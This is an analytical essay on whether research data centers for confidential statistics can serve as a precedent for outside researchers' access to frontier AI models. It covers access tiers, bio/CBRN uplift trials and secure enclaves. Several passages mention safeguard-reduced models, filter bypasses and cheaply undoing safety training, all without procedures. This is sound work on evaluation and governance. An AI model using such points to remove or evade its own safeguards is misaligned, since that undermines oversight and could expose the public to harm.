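# Where research data centers fail as a precedent for access to frontier AI models

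## How controlled data access works and why it is proposed for AI models

Controlled data access lets outside researchers analyse confidential records without receiving a copy. The organisation that holds the records (the custodian) vets the researchers and their project, gives them a place to work that it controls, and inspects whatever they want to take away. The people and firms that the records describe (the data subjects) keep their confidentiality, and the public gets research that nobody could do from published tables. Custodians are usually statistical agencies. More recently, the European Union has written a version of the arrangement into law for large online platforms.

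Several authors now want something similar for artificial intelligence. Providers, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models and control access to them, tend to keep these models closed. A customer can send text to a model and read the reply but cannot look inside it. Outside researchers often need more access than that to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, or why it behaves as it does. The proposal is, roughly, to treat these researchers the way a statistics office treats a visiting economist. Whether that would work depends on details of the statistical arrangement that are easy to miss.

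### One study, from proposal to publication

A research data center is a controlled facility or remote service where approved researchers analyse confidential records and may take out only results that have been checked. The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) illustrate an FSRDC project with a sample timeline for a five-year study of where imported goods go after they reach the United States.

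The economists in the example want to follow shipments past the port to the counties and industries that use the goods, so they need to link import transactions to individual firms and plants. They first talk to the administrator of their local center, who will probably want a two- or three-page outline, and then file a full application. The application must show that the project's purpose is statistical, because the law that covers census records (Title 13 of the US Code) forbids legal, regulatory and commercial uses. It must also explain why public data aren't enough and show that the project's main purpose is to benefit the Census Bureau's own programs. The economists offer, among other benefits, a technical report on how far the existing data overstate imports at the ports. Because records about businesses generally contain federal tax information, the Internal Revenue Service would also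 review the proposal, and the economists would have to promise at least two kinds of benefit, while other projects need only one.

Applicants also have to forecast their results. Reviewers look for what the Bureau calls thin cells, groups so small that a figure about the group reveals something about a member. If a county has only one tyre factory, a figure for tyre imports into that county's factories describes that factory. The Bureau warns that cells become thin very quickly when industry and geography are combined in detail, which is a problem for a study that needs both.

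Once approved, the economists receive Special Sworn Status, which makes them something like temporary staff. The Census Bureau explains in *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) that they face the same penalties as a Bureau employee for disclosing confidential information: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Their duty of confidentiality lasts for life. Nobody has a right to this status. It covers only the approved project and its datasets, and casual browsing is illegal.

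The economists work in a secure research environment, the controlled room or remote desktop from which researchers reach the data. In the room, they use thin clients, which are computers without hard drives. The records and all the processing stay on the Bureau's servers elsewhere. The lab's network has no internet connection, and the Bureau bans laptops, tablets and USB drives. Researchers may bring a phone and listen to music they have already downloaded, but they may not stream it. If the economists want to add an outside dataset, the Bureau's staff must load it for them. Shen and Vilhuber explain in *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data* that working remotely leaves the custodian in full physical control of the machine that does the analysis, which makes it harder for even an authorised user to misuse the data.

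The next step is output checking, the review of results before they leave the secure research environment. It covers everything, including code and handwritten notes, and researchers may not even type a remembered result into an email. Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), researchers prepare a request, the center's administrator reviews it, and a disclosure avoidance officer either approves it or takes it to a review board. Reviewers estimate disclosure risk, the chance that a released result reveals something about an identifiable data subject, so they look more at the sample behind a finding than at the finding itself. Each estimate must be based on a minimum number of people or firms, and samples of business data must also stay within a concentration limit.

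The number of estimates also matters, presumably because figures that are harmless alone can be revealing together. A project gets extra review if it releases more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms in it. The Bureau keeps a running total, so researchers can't avoid this review by splitting a request into smaller ones.

Once the Bureau has emailed the cleared files, the economists publish much as other economists do. They must give the Bureau at least one working paper and at least one technical report. The technical report may contain figures that no reviewer has cleared, but then it stays internal, and only Bureau staff and authorised researchers can read it. This lets the economists record useful findings that are unsafe to publish.

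### The Five Safes

Custodians often describe such arrangements with a framework called the Five Safes, which dates from 2003, when the UK's Office for National Statistics needed a simple way to explain its own secure laboratory. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, attach a question to each of the five. In slightly plainer words, and with the import study as the example, they are:

- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate? This controls the purpose of the work, and the economists dealt with it in their application.
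- Safe people: can the custodian trust these researchers to behave as required? This controls who gets in. Training and the threat of prison belong here.
- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use? This controls where and how the analysis happens, hence the thin clients.
- Safe data: how much could the records themselves reveal? This controls the detail researchers see. The Census Bureau keeps names, addresses and social security numbers out of the centers altogether.
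- Safe outputs: do the results give away anything about a data subject? This controls what leaves.

Desai and colleagues stress that safety here is "a measure, not a state", so each of the five is a matter of degree. They want a custodian to decide how strict to be on each one separately and then ask whether the whole combination is acceptable. When anyone can download a file, the custodian has no control over people, projects or settings, so the data must be close to harmless in themselves. A research data center takes nearly the opposite approach, leaving the records detailed and relying on the other four controls to compensate. AI researchers would seem to want the same trade-off, since a model that its provider has made harmless before the study begins may no longer be worth studying.

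According to the Five Safes website, Statistics New Zealand was the first to adopt the framework, designers of newer secure systems in Australia built on it, and people in France and Germany used its vocabulary to describe systems they already had.

### The platform version

A statistical agency is a public body that benefits from the research it hosts. Social media companies have less reason to welcome outside researchers, so the EU's Digital Services Act compels them to provide access. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, describes how the relevant provision, Article 40(4), works. Researchers can apply for data from very large online platforms if they belong to a university or other research organisation that works on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission. A regulator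 decides whether the researchers and their project qualify, and the Act allows an independent advisory body to help with the vetting.

The platform must then supply the data the approved project needs. This can cover a wide range, as long as the research concerns systemic risks, which are broad harms to society such as the spread of illegal content. Harrington and Vermeulen note only two grounds for refusal: the platform doesn't have the data, or giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, including trade secrets.

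The law already affects AI when a large platform builds a model into its products. Two European campaign and research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used Article 40(4) to ask Microsoft for data that included public use of Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. But these data are still records, and researchers who want to retrain the model or examine its internal workings need access to the model itself.

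### What outsiders want from a closed model

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, so the provider of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model.

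Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data, which changes its weights. Providers use it to turn a raw model into a polite assistant. A tester might use it to see whether the model still has abilities that the assistant never displays. Providers also add safeguards to a deployed model by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. If the model fails to give working instructions for something dangerous, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacked the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. This is why there is demand for a safeguard-reduced model, a version with some or all of the safeguards removed.

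*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the fullest early account of what researchers need. It sorts access into five groups. The first is sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting replies. Fuller sampling access includes output probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. These show how close the model came to picking a different word, so a tester learns more from each query than from the reply alone. The second group is fine-tuning, the third is inspecting the model's internals, and the fourth is modifying them, for example by switching off one component to see what changes. The fifth covers background material such as the training data or related models of different sizes.

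Bucknall and Trager then reviewed 66 AI safety papers to see what kinds of model access the research used. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied a model to which the researchers had internal access, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. No paper on alignment (making models do what people want) or interpretability (explaining how they work inside) relied on an API alone. The sample starts from the publications of five AI organisations and expands through citations, so it probably exaggerates how much of the field sits inside companies. That bias less easily explains the gap in access between company researchers and academics.

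Interviews with 12 researchers also suggest that limited access constrains research. Seven, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on. One wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning, which was impossible without fine-tuning access. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they were studying. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that its makers had not used it. Limited access was less of a problem for researchers testing models' capabilities, since much of that work needed only prompts and replies, than for those in interpretability, where one interviewee said "you'd need everything".

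This account dates from 2023, and some of the complaints about documentation will be out of date, but the basic shortage seems to remain. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside evaluators still often had to work from prompts and replies. The paper addresses the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatory companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves that word vague. The paper proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

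| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the provider discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Prompt it before release; read its written reasoning; use versions without refusal training; switch filters on and off | Sensitive topics in the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, statements about internal tests, how the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
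| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tune it on any data; see output probabilities; change how it picks words; see how the filters respond | Tool and run-time settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Read and alter its internal states; fine-tune it towards a custom objective; test the filters directly | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

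Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within providers' reach, noting that companies had at various times already offered most of its components to someone. No outside evaluator had piloted the white-box access of AL3 on a closed model. Even outside evaluators with less access had little time. Those testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

AL1 gives an evaluator a model that won't refuse requests and the ability to turn its filters on or off, which is more than ordinary customers get, even though this level is called "black-box" access. Even the scheme's most cautious level therefore gives outsiders a model with reduced safeguards.

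### Carrying the arrangement over

Harrington and Vermeulen looked at six companies (OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection) and concluded that providers act as gatekeepers, free to favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens them less commercially. They propose an independently mediated program in which an outside body would select and vet researchers, allocate subsidised API use, and authorise deeper access through a special research API, a sandbox or a system that runs researchers' queries for them. They call Article 40(4) "a similar model" and like it because it leaves companies little room to refuse.

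Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that the program could be voluntary and housed in an existing public body, such as a national AI safety institute. But some providers had been reluctant to give even the UK's institute early access to their models, so they suspect that a law may be necessary. They would not use the program for every study. They say researchers who want to test the product the public uses should do so through the public channel, because a provider might serve researchers a slightly different model.

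Bucknall and Trager propose a similar but less compulsory system. They suggest having an independent board review each project, or a trusted third party mediate between providers and researchers, and they would give each project only the minimum access it needs. That last rule is close to the Census Bureau's practice of approving named datasets for a named study.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that debates about "open" and "closed" models focus too much on whether a provider makes something available and too little on whether anyone can then use it. It divides access into resourcing (computing power and money), technical usability, and utility. For example, anyone may download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally takes at least $200,000 worth of processors. Like the Five Safes, this framework replaces a yes-or-no decision with several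 separate judgements. But Desai and colleagues ask what keeps a use safe, while Solaiman and colleagues ask what makes it possible and what risks come with it. A research data center for models would have to satisfy both frameworks.

The precedent probably appeals largely because it is old. An archived Census Bureau page from 2008 has the same core rules as today's handbook: authorised researchers only, computers with no link to the outside world, all analysis done inside, and a review of everything that leaves. Shen and Vilhuber recall that researchers in the 1980s loaded floppy disks into a stand-alone computer in a locked room. For decades, then, outsiders have studied confidential data and published their findings without publishing the data. Without this precedent, AI providers can seem to have only two choices: releasing the weights, which they cannot take back, or limiting outside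 researchers to the chat interface. A working example of something in between makes it harder to argue that deep access is impossible.

Controlled data access has a long record, but it has not been free of misuse. Shen and Vilhuber treat misuse by authorised users as an inherent risk of letting outsiders in, citing the researcher who passed Facebook users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Charnock and colleagues expect that precautions borrowed from controlled data access (screened staff, on-site reading rooms, logs of who did what), perhaps with newer privacy technology, can likely contain the risks of deeper model access. When they wrote, nobody had yet tried such arrangements for the deepest access.

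Five parts of the arrangement have to keep working when it is applied to models instead of records. First, the arrangement protects against the exposure of facts about people, whereas the worry about a frontier model is often what it could help someone do. Second, the secure research environment has to hold a model that researchers want to change as well as read. Third, output checking has to cover altered weights, prompts and methods, which differ greatly from a table of coefficients. Fourth, somebody has to pay for the scarce computing power that each experiment uses. Fifth, the model's owner is the company under study, whereas a statistical agency protects information about other people.

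## Revealing facts about people compared with giving people new abilities

In privacy-driven access, a statistical agency controls access mainly to stop information about its data subjects from getting out. In hazard-driven access, a provider lets outsiders test a model for dangerous skills, and its controls are mainly meant to stop anyone from coming away better able to do serious harm. Both can involve the same vetting and the same locked room, but less can be known beforehand about the risk in hazard-driven access. Statisticians have a method for capping privacy loss before they release anything, and nobody has an equivalent for capping how much a model adds to someone's ability to do harm.

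### Putting a number on a privacy loss

Re-identification means working out which person a record describes. Suppose a hospital publishes its patients' diagnoses without names but with each patient's birth date, sex and postcode. A neighbour who knows yours may find that only one row fits, and can then read your diagnosis. Attribute disclosure means learning something about a person, which can happen without finding their record. If a table shows that all six men over 80 in a village have the same illness, anyone who knows one of them learns his diagnosis.

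Custodians can remove names and suppress small groups, but how well this works depends on what an attacker already knows. A file that is safe today may become unsafe when somebody else publishes a second file to match it against. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, removes the need to guess. It is a property of the procedure that produces a result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a particular person's record and the other doesn't. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

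Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

Pr stands for probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the custodian chooses. When ε is small, any given result is almost equally likely whether or not the person is in the data.

For instance, a custodian publishing the number of diabetic patients can add random noise scaled to 1/ε, because one patient changes the count by at most one. With ε = 0.5, the published count is typically off by two or three, which hides any one patient's contribution but hardly matters in a count of 10,000.

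The cap also applies to whatever people do with the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an insurer will raise your premium after reading hospital statistics computed without your record. With ε = 0.5, including your record can raise that chance to at most about 1.65%, because e^0.5 is about 1.65. This holds however much else the insurer knows about you, and the custodian can promise it without predicting how insurers will behave.

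The guarantee weakens as more analyses are run on the same data. Under the basic composition rule, their ε values add up, so ten analyses at 0.5 give ε = 5. Since e^5 is about 148, the upper bound on what was a 1% chance that your premium rises becomes 148%, which is no limit. (Applying the inequality to the chance that your premium stays the same gives a ceiling of 99.3%.) Finer accounting can lower the total ε somewhat if the custodian accepts a small chance that the guarantee fails. The Census Bureau responds to the same problem more crudely, by keeping a running total of the estimates it has released.

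### Putting a number on an added ability

For a dangerous finding or a dangerous model, the natural quantity is expected harm:

added harm = people reached × chance that each one tries × added chance of success × damage done

Uplift is how much the model or the finding increases someone's chance of succeeding at a harmful task.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A finding reaches 10,000 people, each of whom has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to use it in an attack. The finding raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The added harm is 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 20 expected deaths.

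The figure of 20 deaths is an average. The finding has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of leading to an extra attack that kills 10,000, and otherwise it adds no deaths. This estimate is very hard to check against experience, because a body that approved 100 such studies would have an 82% chance of seeing no extra attack, and still a 37% chance if the true risk were five times as high.

The inputs are also uncertain. If the chance of trying, the uplift and the damage could each be ten times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from 0.02 to 20,000 deaths. The formula also assumes that the finding doesn't lead more people to try. If making the task easier doubled each person's chance of trying, the added harm in the example would be 50 deaths instead of 20.

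One could write an inequality resembling differential privacy, in which a finding multiplies anyone's chance of success by at most e^ε, but nobody could guarantee it. A custodian of records designs the procedure M and can calculate exactly how much removing one record changes the results. A dangerous ability has no comparable unit to remove, because it comes from many documents and training steps and becomes harmful only when a particular person uses it. The custodian would have to compare a world with the finding to a world without it, and can't run both.

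Differential privacy also holds whatever an attacker already knows, while uplift depends on the attacker's existing knowledge. One missing step may be useless to a novice but all that a trained chemist needs. Findings also don't add up the way ε values do, because nine hints may repeat each other and the tenth may complete a procedure. Knowing that the probability of harm rises by only a modest ratio is less reassuring when the harm is a mass killing, because one success can outweigh all the studies that did no harm.

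The damage from a privacy breach also depends on whether someone misuses the information, such as a leaked diagnosis. Differential privacy limits how much information escapes, without estimating the harm that follows. A provider could try the same approach, but it would have to decide which information to hold back. The Census Bureau can keep names out of its research centers because most economists don't need them, but a safety tester often needs access to the dangerous ability being tested.

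In practice, people rely on judgement instead. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to map the security risks of outside evaluation. They give an indicative severity rating to each combination of six types of access and seven categories of risk, which include theft of the model, ways around its safeguards, and access that continues after it should have ended. They treat weaponisation as a possible result of these risks. The ratings help a provider choose its precautions, but they don't give it a running total across studies like the ε that a custodian can track.

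### What uplift studies measure

Researchers can test uplift directly by giving a model to one group of people and ordinary tools to another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the term's use in AI safety, where the concern is usually added risk, from its use in research on human performance, where it covers any gain. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main term because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity to estimate or the direction of the effect.

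*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of hands-on work in this area, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

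Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence across all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that the models gave some help that isn't reflected in the final success rates.

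That interval is wide enough to change the result of the invented calculation substantially. If the true starting point were the internet group's 6.6%, the models would change the chance of success by between about −5 and +11 percentage points. Using 11 points instead of the invented two would give roughly 110 expected deaths, while −5 points would mean that the models protected people by misleading attackers. Completing a set of laboratory exercises also falls far short of carrying out an attack.

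Studies of computer-based tasks find larger and clearer effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 10 people from non-science backgrounds and 47 with technical training, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had no AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more skilful user would presumably have gained more.

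The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found something similar. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers a study in which non-experts wrote step-by-step protocols for laboratory experiments. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with the internet group (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from chances, so if, say, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the chance.

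Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason to doubt that models help with planning and that practical skill remains the barrier. They re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial for one task that began with a decision on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial therefore probably understates what a novice could gain from a model now.

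Good instructions don't always produce measurable uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with limited training plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, using either a model or a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study distinguished between help with writing a new plan and help with improving an existing one. By one measure the model gave expert-level instructions across the domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

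Providers' own trials tend to be much smaller. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by comparing 12 biologists with PhD-level training who used the model against six who had only the internet. The assisted group wrote significantly better protocols, but these still averaged 4.3 errors, any one of which would have guaranteed failure. Anthropic says that how far measured uplift translates into real-world risk depends on laboratory know-how, operational constraints and access to materials, all of which remain hard to quantify.

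The trials also don't measure most of the terms in the formula, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage one would do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the laboratory trial and how its results changed their view of biological risk. The survey is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but its results are opinions about the risk. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that even for uplift alone, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

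### How each risk changes with time

Personal records stay sensitive for a long time. A diagnosis from decades ago can still embarrass the patient and may reveal something about the patient's children. The US National Archives opens individual census returns to the public only after 72 years. The risk from an old file can grow over time, because each newly published dataset is another chance to match names to records.

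The hazard added by access to a model depends on what a person could have used instead. All the trials above compared AI with ordinary internet tools. That is the right way to test whether AI helps attackers at all, but to inform a decision about access to a closed model, a trial should give its control group the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Safeguards on such a model offer little protection. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite work that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. They also point out that after a download the provider can no longer monitor use, update the safeguards or withdraw the model.

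In December 2025, AISI cited outside data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones, a smaller gap than two years earlier.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine, 2% with today's best open-weight model and 3% with a closed one. With the other invented numbers unchanged, access to the closed model adds 20 expected deaths compared with the search engine but only 10 compared with the open-weight model. Once open-weight models catch up, it adds none, but the total has risen from 10 expected deaths to 30, and it would be higher if the open-weight model reached more than 10,000 people. A small added hazard therefore means that turning the researcher away now prevents little, even if the total risk is high.

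This suggests that some model studies need delay more than permanent secrecy. A researcher at the Census Bureau takes on a lifelong duty of confidentiality, but a finding about what a closed model can do might need protection for only a few months. If a study takes half a year to reach publication, that period could already be over.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the lag. Four to eight months is an overall figure, and the gap in a particular field such as biology may be wider or narrower. The lag is also measured from public release, so an evaluator who gets a model two months before launch has one that is, on the same estimates, six to ten months ahead of the open-weight models. A way around a filter can keep working after the model on which someone found it is replaced, if the provider puts the same filter on the next one. And a dangerous method that a model helps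 someone discover can still be used after open-weight models catch up.

Policy could also change how long open models lag behind closed ones. Toh and Jain want regulators to narrow access as capability and possible harm rise, and to prohibit public downloads of the most capable systems. If governments did this effectively, closed models would stay ahead longer, and deep access to them would stay hazardous longer.

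### Where the contrast weakens

Privacy harms can affect groups as well as individuals. In January 2018, observers noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, without anyone having to identify a soldier. Differential privacy would have helped little, because its cap on how much people's data can change the probability of any result loosens as the group grows. For ten people at ε = 0.5, the probability can change by a factor of e^5, or about 148. Differential privacy also doesn't stop researchers from learning general truths that hurt people. If a study shows that smokers die younger, insurers may charge every smoker more, including those who weren't in the study. The definition deliberately permits this, because otherwise nobody could learn anything from data.

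A statistical agency that holds data about military bases or power stations also has to manage the risk that the data will help someone cause harm. Limiting ε, the privacy-loss parameter in differential privacy, won't solve that problem. One institution may therefore have to avoid both revealing facts about people and giving people dangerous new abilities. But research data centers built their long record mostly by protecting facts about people, so that record is weaker evidence that they could manage the risk from new abilities.

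Access to a language model can also reveal facts about people. Models memorise some of their training data, which can include names and contact details, so a researcher with deep access might extract them. ε is useful for this risk, because developers can train a model with differential privacy by limiting how far each example can change the weights and adding noise to every update, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. This protects information that depends on one person's records, but it is designed to preserve what many sources have in common, such as the chemistry in a hundred textbooks. A model with a low ε could therefore still be good at teaching someone to make poisons.

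A more practical objection is that much safety research gives nobody a dangerous ability. A study of how a model does arithmetic, or of whether it flatters its users, provides about zero uplift, and strict controls on its findings would waste time. But such a study may still need powerful access. Charnock and colleagues give the extreme case of a malicious evaluator who uses a model without refusal training to get help with a cyberattack. Very few people would have this access compared with a public release, but it can be dangerous even if the study's findings are harmless, because the evaluator can misuse the model itself.

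A project with a good purpose can still give people dangerous abilities. In tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and asked them to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that their plans would have taken a team 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist did better than all three with a plant-disease specialist. Anthropic counted this defensive exercise as the strongest single sign of the model's more serious biological risk, ahead of a trial in which non-expert teams planned catastrophic attacks and left critical gaps in every plan.

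## What a secure environment protects when the object of study is a model

Like the records in a research data center, a model can stay on its owner's server while outsiders send it code and receive answers, so the data center is a good precedent for this kind of access. It is a weaker precedent when a study changes the model or when the model can take actions during the study.

### Running code on something the researcher can't see

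Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers put questions to a company's system without seeing inside it. The method is a form of remote execution, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The owner puts the real asset on a secure server and gives the researcher a mock version, with the same format but invented contents.
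2. The researcher writes code that works on the mock version and submits it with an explanation.
3. The owner reads the code and approves or refuses it.
4. The server runs the approved code on the real asset.
5. The researcher receives the result and learns nothing else about the asset.

The Census Bureau lets researchers see the records and then checks what they take away. With remote execution, the owner does most of the checking at the start, by reading the code.

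The French video platform Dailymotion tried this in 2023 through the Christchurch Call, a coalition against online extremism formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Dailymotion uploaded data on its videos and how strongly its algorithm recommended each one. Outside researchers used mock data to write code that tested whether the algorithm disproportionately amplified highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved the code, and the results showed that the algorithm did not. Beers and Toner say the project avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the real data.

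That study was about an AI system, but the protected asset was still a table of records. A 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), came closer to model access. Each side had information to keep from the other. A provider doesn't want an evaluator to copy its weights, and a government doesn't want a company to read its test questions about biological weapons.

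The trial used a hardware enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that runs agreed code and keeps data hidden from the machine's operator. A secure research environment, by contrast, is a place where people work. Before the enclave receives anything secret, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software on it, and a verification service checks that the fingerprint matches what both sides expect. Each side then sends its asset in through an encrypted channel. Both sides have to trust the chip and whoever runs the verification service, but not the cloud company that owns the computer.

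Both assets in the trial were public stand-ins. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and UK AISI supplied questions from a biology dataset called CAMEL. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the data were in place. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the participants' own account by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, gives more detailed timings for a sample of five rows. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, and most of that time was spent on the steps people had to do. Moving the assets, running the code and returning the results took only 71 seconds.

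Beers and Toner conclude that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer "conclusive excuses" for keeping researchers out. But in every deployment they describe, the owner could still veto any question, so they don't expect the technology to be enough and also want laws that require owners to accept important research.

### How far the enclave results go

The 2024 trial used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and neither side put confidential material at risk. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting both organisations' real confidential assets. OpenMined reached that goal in August 2026 with Google DeepMind. Two outside bodies, the AI auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased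 prompts. They couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses.

Google DeepMind (2026) says the purpose of the secure environment is to prevent benchmark contamination, which makes a model's score less meaningful because the model has already seen the test questions. A research data center offers researchers no comparable protection. The Census Bureau can inspect everything its visitors do, though an economist studying imports has little reason to object.

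The pilot strengthens Beers and Toner's argument where the concern is theft, but it does much less about dangerous outputs. An enclave hides the assets and proves which code ran, but neither property makes the output safe. Suppose the approved code asks a model without refusal training for 500 laboratory protocols and returns the text. The enclave would correctly certify that this code ran and would then deliver the protocols. An ordinary API also gives the provider a chance to notice what was sent, which it would lose if it couldn't see the responses.

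The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing that only scores may leave the secure environment. Trask and colleagues had researchers submit their code with policies on inputs, outputs and running conditions, so the output policy could include this rule. The rule suits tests with known answers but not exploratory work, where researchers often have to read a model's replies to decide what to ask next.

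Mock assets also work less well for models than for data. Code that runs on a mock table will usually run on the real one, and the researcher can plan the whole analysis in advance. A mock model can match the real one's input and output formats, but it reveals little about how the real model behaves. A researcher who finds something odd in the real model would have to seek approval repeatedly to follow it up.

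OpenMined is also trying to let evaluators keep their code private. Beers and Toner expect this to allow more sophisticated research with less oversight by the owner. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) already allows partly redacted code. Hiding code makes the evaluator more independent, but it also makes a dangerous request harder for anyone else to spot.

Model size is a separate problem. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the largest need many of them. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents a prototype for verifiable safety tests, noted that GPU enclaves did not then support several GPUs working together. Trask and colleagues add that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster of enclaves could reveal proprietary details, and they list this as an open research problem. The Gemini pilot shows that enclaves can handle a commercial model, although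 Flash-Lite was the lightest in its family.

Researchers can also use enclaves for more than sending prompts and reading replies. The think tank Pour Demain used them to run an interpretability tool from UK AISI that can record and steer a model's internal activity. Tinfoil (2026), which supplied the enclaves, reports an overhead of 33–38%. That overhead is significant but hardly prohibitive, which weakens the objection that protected hardware only allows shallow testing.

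Fine-tuning is harder, and none of these trials included it. Ordinary full fine-tuning takes roughly eight times as much memory as running a model, because the computer must store several extra numbers for every weight. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes to run and over 1,100 for ordinary full fine-tuning, while the H100 chip in the 2024 trial has 80 gigabytes of memory. Methods that train only a small add-on need far less. Fine-tuning also leaves altered weights in the enclave, and the two sides have to agree beforehand on what happens to them.

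The most secure design is also the least like a laboratory. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. The design aims at Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction) and uses mathematical proof to check the most important components.

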